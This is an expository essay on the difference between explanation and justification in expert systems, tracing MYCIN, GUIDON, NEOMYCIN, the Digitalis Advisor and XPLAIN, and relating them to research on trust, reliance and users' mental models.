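# Explanation and Justification in Expert Systems: Trust Without Understanding

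## Expert systems and the two questions a user can ask

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialist field by applying knowledge its builders collected from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. Research on such programs began at Stanford University in the mid-1960s with DENDRAL, which worked out the molecular structure of unknown organic compounds. Large companies adopted the technology widely in the 1980s. A user may ask how the program reached its advice and why that advice is sound. The two questions require different information, and a program that can answer one may be unable to answer the other.

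### How a rule produces advice

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and associations about a subject, and the inference engine applies them to a particular case. Because the two are separate, someone can read, add or correct a rule without working on the inference engine.

Their own system, MYCIN, advised physicians on bacterial infections and grew to about 500 rules. One of them, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1984), helps to identify an organism grown from a patient's sample. In plain words, it works like this:

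- **Rule:** if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, for *Bacteroides*.
- **Facts on file:** organism 1 is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic.
- **Result:** the program records that organism 1 is *Bacteroides*, with strength 0.6.

All three conditions hold, so the rule "fires", meaning the engine adds its conclusion to the patient's file. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the laboratory is unsure of some of the facts, the engine gives the whole "if" part the certainty of its least certain condition and lowers the certainty of the conclusion accordingly.

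An expert system reaches its advice by chaining rules, so that the conclusion of one serves as a condition of the next. The engine can run a chain forward from the data or backward from a goal. MYCIN mostly ran backward. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and fetched every rule that bore on it. It then treated each unknown condition in those rules as a new goal, and prompted the physician for an answer when no rule could supply one. In van Melle's sample consultation, about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, the physician responds to dozens of these prompts and then receives a prescription for 119 mg of gentamicin every eight hours for ten days.

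Buchanan and Shortliffe describe engineers helping experts to build a system, which other people later use to get advice. The people who must act on that advice therefore took no part in writing the rules.

### Questioning a consultant

Physicians were used to questioning specialists' advice long before programs could give any. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) starts from this fact. A physician may ask a human consultant whether they considered some factor, or how much a particular finding counted. Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Advisor, a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is hard to administer because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one.

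If a human consultant recommends three-quarters of the usual dose of digitalis, the physician may ask how the consultant reached that figure. The consultant might answer that the patient's blood calcium is above 10, and that for such patients the consultant multiplies the dose by 0.75. (Both numbers come from the Digitalis Advisor's code.) If the physician then asks why that is sound, the consultant has to explain that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and that together they can bring on a dangerous rhythm. The first answer reports what the consultant did, while the second gives medical facts that would be true even if the consultant had never thought of them.

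From here on, an *explanation* is an account of how a system actually reached its output. A *justification* is a set of reasons for thinking a recommendation sound, whether or not the system used them. One could check an explanation of the Digitalis Advisor's dose against the record of what the program executed, and a justification against pharmacology. Either can fail without the other, since a program might accurately describe how it applied a foolish rule, and a good medical argument might accompany a dose that the program reached some other way. Not all writers in the field use the two words this way, and some count justification as a type of explanation.

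Real users do ask both questions. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Advisor and answered their questions in person as they went. One user thought the program's target for the amount of drug in the body looked a little low and asked how it was calculated. The program's own routines could have answered that. Another asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make the heart more sensitive to digitalis, an answer the program could not have given. Wording also confused users. One could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were abnormal but not getting worse. The trials were informal and Swartout attempted no formal analysis, so they show that users ask both questions but not how often.

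The program could not justify its own reduction because it lacked the medical reasons behind the rule. The programmer had needed those reasons to write the rule, but nobody put them in the program because it could run without them. Swartout compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

### Trust, reliance and understanding

A good answer to either question might change how a user feels about the system, what the user knows about it, or what the user does with its advice. These effects are separate, and much confusion in the literature comes from studies that measure one and report another.

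Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is an act, here that of following the system's advice. The distinction remains standard in current work such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two. Reliance is appropriate when users follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but users can rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

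A *mental model* is a user's picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do and where it will fail. The picture can be wrong, and it need not include how the system works internally. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without knowing the thermodynamic cycle behind them. *Understanding* here means correctly grasping how the system works and what its output depends on. It usually improves a mental model, though people can know the facts about a mechanism and still fail to use them to predict its behavior.

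Suppose four physicians have access to a hospital's dosing program. Adams thinks it is excellent but never has time to run it, and so trusts the program without relying on it. Baker thinks it is unreliable but follows it anyway, because hospital policy requires a written reason for every departure. Chen has memorized all the rules but has never worked out what they imply for a patient with failing kidneys, and has no opinion yet on whether the program is any good. Diaz has not seen a single rule but has the best mental model of the program among the four. After two hundred cases, Diaz can predict which patients will get too high a dose, and ignores the program for exactly those patients.

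All of these people are plausible. Lee and See describe operators like Adams, who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Baker resembles some of the eight graduate students whom Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*. The students had a low opinion of AI systems' accuracy but relied on them heavily because the systems were available at two in the morning and would not judge them. They trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions. The interviews show that this pattern occurs, though eight are too few to establish how common it is.

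Diaz, Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would place higher. People predicted well, even for algorithms built on large language models, when the ranking followed one familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When any of those conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance, including for some very simple algorithms, such as a basic count of terms. An algorithm's complexity mattered less than whether people already had a concept that fitted its behavior.

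The gap between understanding and appropriate reliance is the least intuitive of these. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant, and planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. Half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant; the other half also learned how it worked. The second group understood the system better, but their letters had more grammatical errors and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. In the pilot study, which had eight participants, flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, against 22% for the rest, so it would be rash to conclude that understanding makes people careless. Still, the main result is evidence against assuming that users who know how a system works will catch its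 mistakes.

### The claim about justification

The builders of MYCIN hoped that persuasion and understanding would go together. Buchanan and Shortliffe, in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), list both among the reasons for a system to explain itself, along with debugging, education and acceptance. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a consultant's advice, so they must understand why the advice is appropriate, and sometimes need persuading that it is. In their view, showing physicians the knowledge base and the line of reasoning is the way to persuade them. They expect a user who sees how the system handled several test cases, and finds the process reasonable, to trust it more readily on new ones.

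Thirty-five years later a review for the explainable-AI program of DARPA, the US defense research agency, raised the possibility that persuasion might take a shorter route. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that a justification can be deceptive, because it may aim to make the user believe a result without drawing on the background knowledge that fed into the decision. Their example is an argument from authority: telling users that a system was built on "the input of the best physicians in the country". Such a statement, they write, "may support adoption but may not be genuine". Justifications of this sort may serve to establish trust or secure reliance while telling users little about the system's strengths and limitations, and so fail to help them form a mental model. (Mueller and colleagues count something as an explanation only if it in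 fact helps a particular person understand, which is a different test from matching the process.)

In the digitalis case, the sentence praising the physicians gives a user some reason to expect good doses, if it is true. It doesn't let the user predict that the dose will drop when calcium passes 10, or guess which kinds of patient the experts forgot to provide for. Swartout wanted explanation partly to help users spot such omissions. Rules of thumb that serve most patients can go wrong in unusual cases, and an expert system's competence is often narrow, so a user needs some way to notice when a case falls outside it. The praise doesn't help with this because it is the same for every case.

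A justification with real medical content does better, but Mueller and colleagues have a reservation about it too, because reasons for one decision are local. They explain why this patient gets this dose, and a user may read many of them without learning how the system behaves in general.

The 2019 passage is cautiously worded ("may", "sometimes") and reports no experiment. It cites STEAMER in support, a 1980s tool meant to help experts build their own knowledge bases. The passage makes several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Systems that people have built can show whether a program can produce a justification and what its builders must store to make that possible, but not what a reader understands from it. Deciding whether justification and explanation really differ, and when an expert's standing is a good reason for belief, requires conceptual argument. Surveys record what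 users say they want, which may not be what helps them.

Testing the claims about effects requires controlled experiments that keep the advice the same and vary the reasons given for it. Counting how often people accept the advice tests whether a justification increases adoption. To test whether it leaves people without a mental model of the system, experimenters must ask them to predict its next output or spot its errors. Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for these experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that such records preserve what users say next but mostly miss what they privately believe and later decide.

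Language models pose a problem that MYCIN's users did not face. They produce fluent reasons on request, but nothing guarantees that those reasons played any part in the answer. Experimenters can test whether they did by changing something that sways a model's answer and checking whether its stated reasons mention the change.

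## What MYCIN could explain and could not justify

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the rule under consideration in LISP, the project's programming language. At their weekly meetings, the Stanford group realized that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they expected the translated rules to give the user "a partial justification" of each question the program asked. The limits of this justification became clear when William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, tried to teach medical students from the same rules.

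### How the program answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN kept a tree-shaped record as it ran. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the rules the program had tried for that goal and whether each had succeeded. If testing a rule raised a new goal, that goal went on a branch below. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands for moving around this tree. WHY went up a level and displayed the goal behind the current question and the rule that connected the two. HOW went down and displayed the rules or answers that had established a fact. In one of the paper's examples, the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital. WHY displays a rule for working out the organism's general category, with three conditions already met and one still open. When the user applies HOW to the condition that the organism is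 gram-negative, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN generated its English explanations directly from its rules. Its developers wrote every rule using about 60 basic functions, each with a sentence template, and the program filled in the blanks. Nobody had to write a separate explanation that might no longer match the rule after the rule changed. This gave the explanations high fidelity, meaning they closely matched what the program had done. But the program could not read its own inference engine as it could its rules, so programmers wrote what they knew of the engine into the answering routines by hand, and a later change to the engine could have left those routines out of date.

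Users could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When one user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the only rule that could have identified streptococcus and reported that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the book version of a 1983 paper, prints a longer exchange. The patient, J. Smith, has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Question 23 is whether Smith is a "compromised host", a person whose defenses against infection are down. The user types WHY three times before answering, and each reply goes one link further up the chain:

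1. The answer will help to determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. That will help to determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed definitely has not.
3. That will help to identify the organisms causing the infection. By Rule 543, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, and the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, there is some evidence for *E. coli* (strength 0.4) and weaker evidence for two other bacteria.

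The user then types NO. Rules 343 and 395 fire, the program records that Smith has had no steroids, and Rule 543 fails. The program never asks about steroids directly, but if the user later asks how it ruled them out, it cites Rule 395 and question 23. This helps a physician who typed NO without thinking of a recent course of steroids. The physician can see what the program inferred from the answer and catch the mistake without a theory of infection.

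MYCIN could not explain to a physician why steroids should point to *E. coli*. It treated every WHY as a request for the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served, so typing WHY again only led further up the chain of rules and goals. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, noted in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer a WHY in any other sense.

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) includes another MYCIN consultation, in which WHY displays a rule linking crowded living conditions to the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*. Below the rule is the line "Author: Yu", which refers to Victor Yu, a physician and one of the main writers of the meningitis rules. The display gave a reader only Yu's name and the rule's strength of 0.2 for deciding whether to believe the rule.

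### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay about a single rule, which barred the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight (under seven in some of his papers). Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls knowing what all the words meant without understanding why the rule was correct. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation, and permanently discolors the teeth. People do not want black teeth, so physicians avoid giving the drug to young children. MYCIN contained neither the chemistry nor the social fact.

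The omission matters most when the rule gives bad advice. Suppose a four-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. Anyone who knows that the rule is meant to protect the child's teeth can see that following it now might let the child die. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, concludes that people need a rule's justification so that they can break the rule and know the consequences.

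Another rule concluded that an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. Mueller, Clancey and colleagues point out that MYCIN's model of disease did not include how living there causes an infection. People in the valley encounter an organism called *Coccidioides*. *Coccidioides* meningitis once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, and newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism there. The rule was no help with these patients because it tested where they lived, but a physician who knew why living in the valley mattered could work out what had happened.

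The reason behind each rule also indicates where the rule fails. Tetracycline's effect on teeth shows when to ignore a rule whose conditions are met, and the habitat of *Coccidioides* shows when to suspect the disease even though the rule's conditions are not met. This somewhat weakens the complaint that justifications are local. A reason for one dose may be local, but a reason for a rule covers every patient the rule was meant for, including some its author did not consider.

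MYCIN's builders did not at first see the omission as a defect. According to Mueller and colleagues, turning a program's trace into readable English was already a substantial advance. The builders also expected users to be broadly familiar with such rules of thumb, and to simply follow the advice once experts had tested and certified the program. Users would then be accepting the advice on authority, which is hard to reconcile with the builders' stated hope of persuading physicians by showing them the reasoning.

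Teaching with MYCIN's rules exposed the gap. Clancey's tutoring program GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, used the roughly 450 rules MYCIN then had to take medical students through cases. It was the first tutor built on top of a complex expert system, according to *Tutoring from MYCIN's Knowledge Base*. In one trial, a student suggested that *Neisseria* was causing an infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though one of MYCIN's own rules named *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55.

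The rule had not fired because some of its other conditions were still unknown, and GUIDON had no way to identify age as the condition with the medical connection. It could not safely have assumed this, because another rule suggests the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, where the age condition only prevents the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. GUIDON's reply was accurate in reporting that MYCIN had drawn no conclusion from the patient's age, but wrong as a comment on the student's medical reasoning.

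### Strategy, structure and support

To identify what was missing, Clancey examined the rule set and distinguished three kinds of knowledge that surround a rule. *Strategy* is the plan that orders goals and hypotheses. *Structure* is the categories used to find the rules a strategy requires. *Support* is the reason for believing that a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, with the emphasis on making something clear more than on showing that it is right.

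The steroids rule, Rule 543, involves strategy, structure, and support. The strategy is that a physician listing possible causes looks for anything that would widen the list. The structure is the classification of steroids as something that compromises a patient's defenses and of *E. coli* as an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. The support is that steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

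Support justifies a rule, while strategy and structure describe how a problem solver gets from one step to the next and so belong to a fuller explanation. MYCIN represented strategy and structure only implicitly. Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacterial meningitis, which makes the program settle the general question before the specific one. But the program had no record that anyone had chosen this order, or why.

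Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical rationale to record. The system tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended only on when someone had entered the rules. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the complete and true explanation was that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A physician given that explanation would know exactly why the questions came in that order but would learn nothing about meningitis.

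The support for a rule also varies in kind. Clancey found four types of justification among MYCIN's rules:

| Type | What the rule rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Properties that define a class | A gram-negative, anaerobic, rod-shaped organism may be *Bacteroides* |
| Cause | A process linking condition and conclusion | Steroids make certain bacterial infections more likely |
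| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Domain fact | A definition within medicine | A drug given by mouth that the gut absorbs poorly was not given adequately |

Most of these kinds of rule can be justified by stating the property, fact or definition behind them. Causal rules are harder to justify, partly because medicine often doesn't know the whole cause. Clancey follows the computer scientist Peter Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker in separating bare correlations, links whose direction is known but whose conditions are not, and mechanisms that science has modeled well. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were of the second kind. A certainty factor of 0.4 on such a rule might reflect both how often a cause produces a disease and how dangerous it would be to leave that disease out when choosing drugs. MYCIN printed the number, and a physician could easily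 have mistaken it for a probability.

An explanation has to stop somewhere, even when the cause is well understood. The reasoning behind the tetracycline rule runs from the drug to chelation, discolored teeth, an undesirable change in the body, and the advice to avoid the drug. One could add steps between any two of these until the explanation reached the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, people are satisfied much sooner, when the reason connects with something they already accept. Clancey notes, for example, that nobody feels compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth.

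He wrote a small program to test this on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated the conditions of each rule as steps in the usual course of an infection: organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and produce symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholics can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that they are compromised hosts. Most rules supplied evidence for only one step, so the reader had to know the rest. Someone unaware that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the throat would not see why the rule named that organism.

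Rewriting the rules so that MYCIN reasoned through the causal steps itself would put the justification in its trace, but Clancey objected that physicians often cannot observe those steps. They diagnose the infection and infer from it how the organism entered the body. He concluded that a system should store its causal knowledge alongside the rules, partly duplicating them. Such a system could justify its advice with a sound reason that it had not used to reach that advice.

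NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, dealt mainly with strategy and structure. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes how the program moved the diagnostic procedure into separate "meta-rules", which determine what to do next and contain no medical terms. When a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in the hospital, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was looking generally into past medical history and that some general questions remained. This is a better explanation than MYCIN's, but it doesn't justify any medical rule. Clancey deliberately avoided justifying the rules because he was wary of what he called the "bottomless pit of support explanations". Swartout's program XPLAIN attempted this by keeping a record of the medical principles behind its own code.

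### What the experts could not say

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not say why the rules were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. This suggests that MYCIN's experts did not simply have the reasons in mind and leave them out of the rules. These observations come from years of interviews, but Clancey gives no count of physicians or rules.

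His account is plausible. The reasoning that leads from a patient's young age to avoiding tetracycline is the same every time, so an experienced physician does not need to go through it. Some experts may never have learned why the rule holds. A physician who says "under eight, no tetracycline" may therefore be explaining the decision completely, while the chemistry of growing teeth is a justification that someone could look up afterwards.

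This makes it harder to say what a program's justification should contain. When knowledge engineers ask an expert for the reason behind a rule, the expert may work one out on the spot. That reason can still be true and support the advice, but it may not have influenced the expert's decision, or the research or training from which the expert learned the rule.

False reasons can also be useful. Low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial rather than fungal or viral meningitis. Teachers had long told medical students to remember this by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research discredited that account, but Clancey still considered it a good mnemonic because the sign is real. He cites it as common teaching practice, not as a tested memory aid.

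The glucose story justifies a true conclusion with a false reason. It helps a student who only has to recall the rule, but it would be a poor guide for deciding when the rule fails, which is where the true accounts of tetracycline and *Coccidioides* were most useful. A user convinced by the story could not tell from the rule's successes that the reason was false.

### Justifications as design rationales

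In the original paper, Clancey treated support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Ten years later, he rejected that view and called it a "design rationale", an account of why the builders made the model as they did. He argued that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they apply it. A good rationale should therefore record what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had been using it. For the tetracycline rule, it might record which recommendations for children had led the team to add the rule, and what they thought the program was for.

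Tetracycline discolors growing teeth regardless of a program's purpose, but that fact alone does not determine whether the program should drop the drug from its list, keep it and warn the physician, or make an exception for desperate cases. Those are design decisions, and the reasons for them can go out of date even when the pharmacology stays the same.

Clancey also came to reject the earlier work's view of expertise, in which knowledge passed from experts to the program and then down to users. He compared the knowledge engineers in this view to priests who write down the word from above and hand it on as commandments. In 1975 he had labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

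Given a second chance, he would have shown medical students what MYCIN could do on a few cases, then challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it would fail on and to explain why. He never ran this exercise, so its value is untested. Its aim is to give students a mental model of the program's limits, which they could not have got from reading a justification of every rule in MYCIN.

### How far one system can carry the argument

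MYCIN shows that a program can explain its steps accurately without being able to justify them, and can give good advice without containing the reasons for its rules. It did well in several formal evaluations, and Clancey ends his critique by reminding readers that it was influential because it worked.

Clancey compared MYCIN with several other well-known systems of the period and found that none of them represented support knowledge, which suggests the problem was widespread. It was not universal, since Mueller and colleagues describe medical programs of the same years that stored the links between diseases and symptoms in a network called OWL and could display them in a trace. They add that no model can include the reason for every rule of thumb, because some causes are poorly understood and others would take a great deal of science to explain.

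Most of Clancey's evidence comes from teaching, where students have to remember rules and apply them on their own. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) argues that inexperienced users of a consultation program raise most of the same issues. That is reasonable, but a specialist who wants a quick second opinion may not need to know the chemistry of teeth.

MYCIN's history also doesn't show whether better justifications would have won physicians over, because most of them never used the program enough to be put off by a rule it could not justify. Physicians never used it routinely, according to a Stanford project history that *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) reproduces. Several researchers blamed the failure of early expert systems on users' inability to follow the reasoning, but Mueller and colleagues list more mundane obstacles for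 MYCIN between 1975 and 1980: someone had to enter all the patient data by hand, a consultation took 20 minutes, and the clinics and wards had no computer terminals.

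## Programs built to justify their advice

Like MYCIN, the Digitalis Advisor could give advice without storing the medical reasons for its rules. Swartout compared this to a cook following a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) argued that translating the code into better English could not supply the missing reasons. He proposed having a second program write the Digitalis Advisor and record why it wrote each step.

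### Stored answers and translated code

The quickest way to make a program justify its advice is to write the justifications in advance. A programmer guesses what users will ask, writes the answers, and attaches each one to the part of the program it describes. These prewritten answers are usually called canned text. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) gives an early example from 1972, a program that evaluated disorders of the body's salts and acidity.

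A canned answer can contain a good justification, but nothing ties it to the code. The Digitalis Advisor at first reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever a patient's potassium fell below a threshold. A later version made a larger reduction the lower the potassium was. If the program had stored a sentence describing the fixed reduction, it would have kept printing it after the change, and a physician would have had no way to tell that it was out of date. Swartout adds that the programmer has to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. The program also cannot interpret its stored sentences, so it cannot shorten an answer or point out that two answers are alike.

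Translating the code, as MYCIN did with its rules, avoids this drift. The old Digitalis Advisor also worked this way, and its output was accurate but hard to use. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Its account of a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, listed four actions. Three only updated internal lists, and the fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, so the physician had to work out that the dose would fall by a third.

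### Writing the program from its reasons

XPLAIN starts from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains facts about digitalis and the heart, mostly causes and effects, but no instructions. The *domain principles* are general methods for tasks such as prescribing a drug. Swartout compares the facts to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, and the methods to what they learn in the next two by watching experienced practitioners.

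An automatic program writer combines the two. It splits a broad goal into smaller ones until it reaches operations the computer can carry out directly, such as comparing two numbers. XPLAIN keeps the resulting tree of goals, called the *refinement structure*, after the program is finished. When a user asks a question, an English generator finds the current step in this tree and turns the relevant parts into sentences.

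The rule that lowers the dose for patients with high calcium comes about as follows:

1. The program writer starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a principle for that goal: if a drug and some finding can both cause the same dangerous change, give less of the drug to patients who have the finding.
3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit. Extra digitalis increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. High calcium and low potassium also increase automaticity, so both fit.
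4. It fills in the principle's method once for each finding. For calcium, the result is "if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise maintain it".
5. It works out what should happen to a patient who has both findings, and arranges the two checks accordingly.
6. It keeps splitting goals such as "reduce the dose" until only comparisons, arithmetic and similar operations remain.

The fifth step requires some medical knowledge, because if high calcium caused low potassium, reducing the dose for each would count one problem twice. The program writer therefore checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other, and that having both is worse than having one. Both conditions hold, so the finished program runs the checks in turn and passes the reduced dose from the first to the second. The program writer also requires each reduction to be a multiplication, because repeated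 subtraction could push the dose below zero. If both reductions multiplied the dose by 0.8, the dose for a patient with both findings would fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The principle in the second step doesn't mention digitalis. Swartout expected it to work for other drugs too, once someone supplied a domain model for them.

### The answers about potassium and calcium

When a user asks the rebuilt Advisor why it asks for the potassium level, it prints that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks the same about calcium, the program answers more briefly that high calcium also increases automaticity, so it reduces the dose as it does for low potassium. It leaves out fibrillation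 this time because it keeps track of what it has already told the user.

The first sentence of each of these answers comes from the goal above the current step in the tree, the middle ones from the facts that matched the principle, and the last from the filled-in method. Swartout notes that the routines for producing English were not very different from the old ones, and credits most of the improvement to the stored record. Steps needed only to run the program, such as updating lists, are labeled so that the generator skips them when the reader is a physician. A maintainer can choose to include them in the explanations.

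The rebuilt Advisor also keeps a trace of each run. In one example, the patient's calcium is 13. The program prints that this is above its threshold of 11, and that it multiplied the dose of 0.25 by a constant of 0.8 to get 0.20. The old Advisor used a threshold of 10 and a constant of 0.75, but the causal argument would be the same with either pair of numbers. It supports giving this patient less digitalis, but not a cut of one-fifth in particular. The causal links in the model have no numerical weights, and XPLAIN prompts the developer for such numbers where the program needs them. A physician who wants to know when the dose will change, and by how much, still needs the trace.

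XPLAIN can also describe a principle directly. The old program summarized its sensitivity checks as a list of six factors followed by a calculation, with no explanation of what the factors had in common or how the program would respond to them. XPLAIN describes the program as looking for findings that cause a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, and reducing the dose when it detects one. It then lists the three findings considered: high calcium, low potassium and damaged heart muscle.

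A physician could use this description to look for omissions. For example, Swartout mentions elsewhere in the paper that a recent heart attack also increases automaticity. It seems to fit the description but isn't among the three. The paper doesn't show whether physicians would use the description this way, because Swartout judged the new answers by comparing them with the old ones and reports no trial with users.

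### When the reasons did their work

XPLAIN writes the Advisor before any patient arrives, and the program is static after that, as Swartout points out in a footnote. During a consultation, the Advisor compares 13 with 11 and multiplies 0.25 by 0.8. It does not look up ventricular fibrillation, and it would compute the same dose if someone erased the domain model. The causal answer therefore justifies the dose but does not explain how the program computed it.

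The justification still accurately describes how the rule got into the program. If the developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the program writer again, the new Advisor would have no calcium rule. A canned sentence about automaticity might contain the same words, but deleting it would change only what the user reads. Mueller and colleagues worried about justifications that make no use of the knowledge that fed into a decision. XPLAIN's justifications do use that knowledge, although the program writer applied it when creating the rule, and the Advisor doesn't use it when the rule fires.

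The record covers the automatic program writer's steps, which may differ from the thinking of the people who built the original Advisor. Swartout tried to reproduce the old program's behavior wherever possible, and chose principles that would produce it. The record is an accurate history of how the new code was written, but part of the rationale it gives is a reconstruction of other people's work.

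An accurate record can also contain a false reason. The program and its justifications come from the same domain model, so a mistake in the model produces both a bad rule and an argument for it.

Myxedema shows how such a mistake might come to light. The old Advisor treated it as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, like high calcium. When Swartout tried to fit it into the causal model, its effects did not add to those of the other findings in the way the principle required. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belongs in the calculation of how fast the patient excretes digitalis. The old program had run with this error, and having to state the reason for the rule exposed it. But a person noticed the problem and looked it up. If the developers had simply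 drawn an arrow from myxedema to automaticity, XPLAIN would have printed a fluent argument for the old rule.

XPLAIN remained a prototype. It covered major portions of the Digitalis Advisor, but not the model of excretion or the routines for judging whether a patient was improving. It could not explain some of its medical checks, such as whether two findings are worse than one. It also could not show a physician how much a recommendation mattered. Following the Advisor exactly might mean waking a patient at two in the morning for a dose of digitalis, although the drug stays in the body so long that a few hours make no real difference.

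### From XPLAIN to a general framework

Swartout and others developed the approach into a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, intended for building many different programs. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris illustrates it with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp code. For example, it recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETF can store it in more kinds of places.

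A conventional expert system would contain only the rule "replace SETQ with SETF". The new framework derives this rule from the general principle of applying changes that make a program easier to maintain, and from the fact that SETF is the more general command. Paris concedes that some programmers will deny that this replacement makes a program easier to maintain, but she considers it critical that users who disagree can see why the system made the recommendation. They can then identify the premise they reject. Such a justification can give users grounds for rejecting the advice, which an assurance that good programmers wrote the system could not.

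In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list fidelity as the first requirement, citing Swartout's 1983 and 1990 papers for it. They write that an explanation "must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning" to earn trust. A program can ensure this only by building its text directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, which rules out canned text and templates that a programmer wrote in advance.

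This requirement must allow reasons used in designing the program, or XPLAIN's own answers would fail it. It also permits a one-sided selection of true statements. In Moore and Paris's example, the program plans its answer about SETF with the explicit goal of persuading the user to make the change. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands, and the program picks the one that affects ease of maintenance. Everything it prints is true and part of the real rationale, but the plan doesn't require it to mention drawbacks. An answer can therefore be faithful and still be designed to persuade, so a user who wants a balanced assessment needs more than fidelity.

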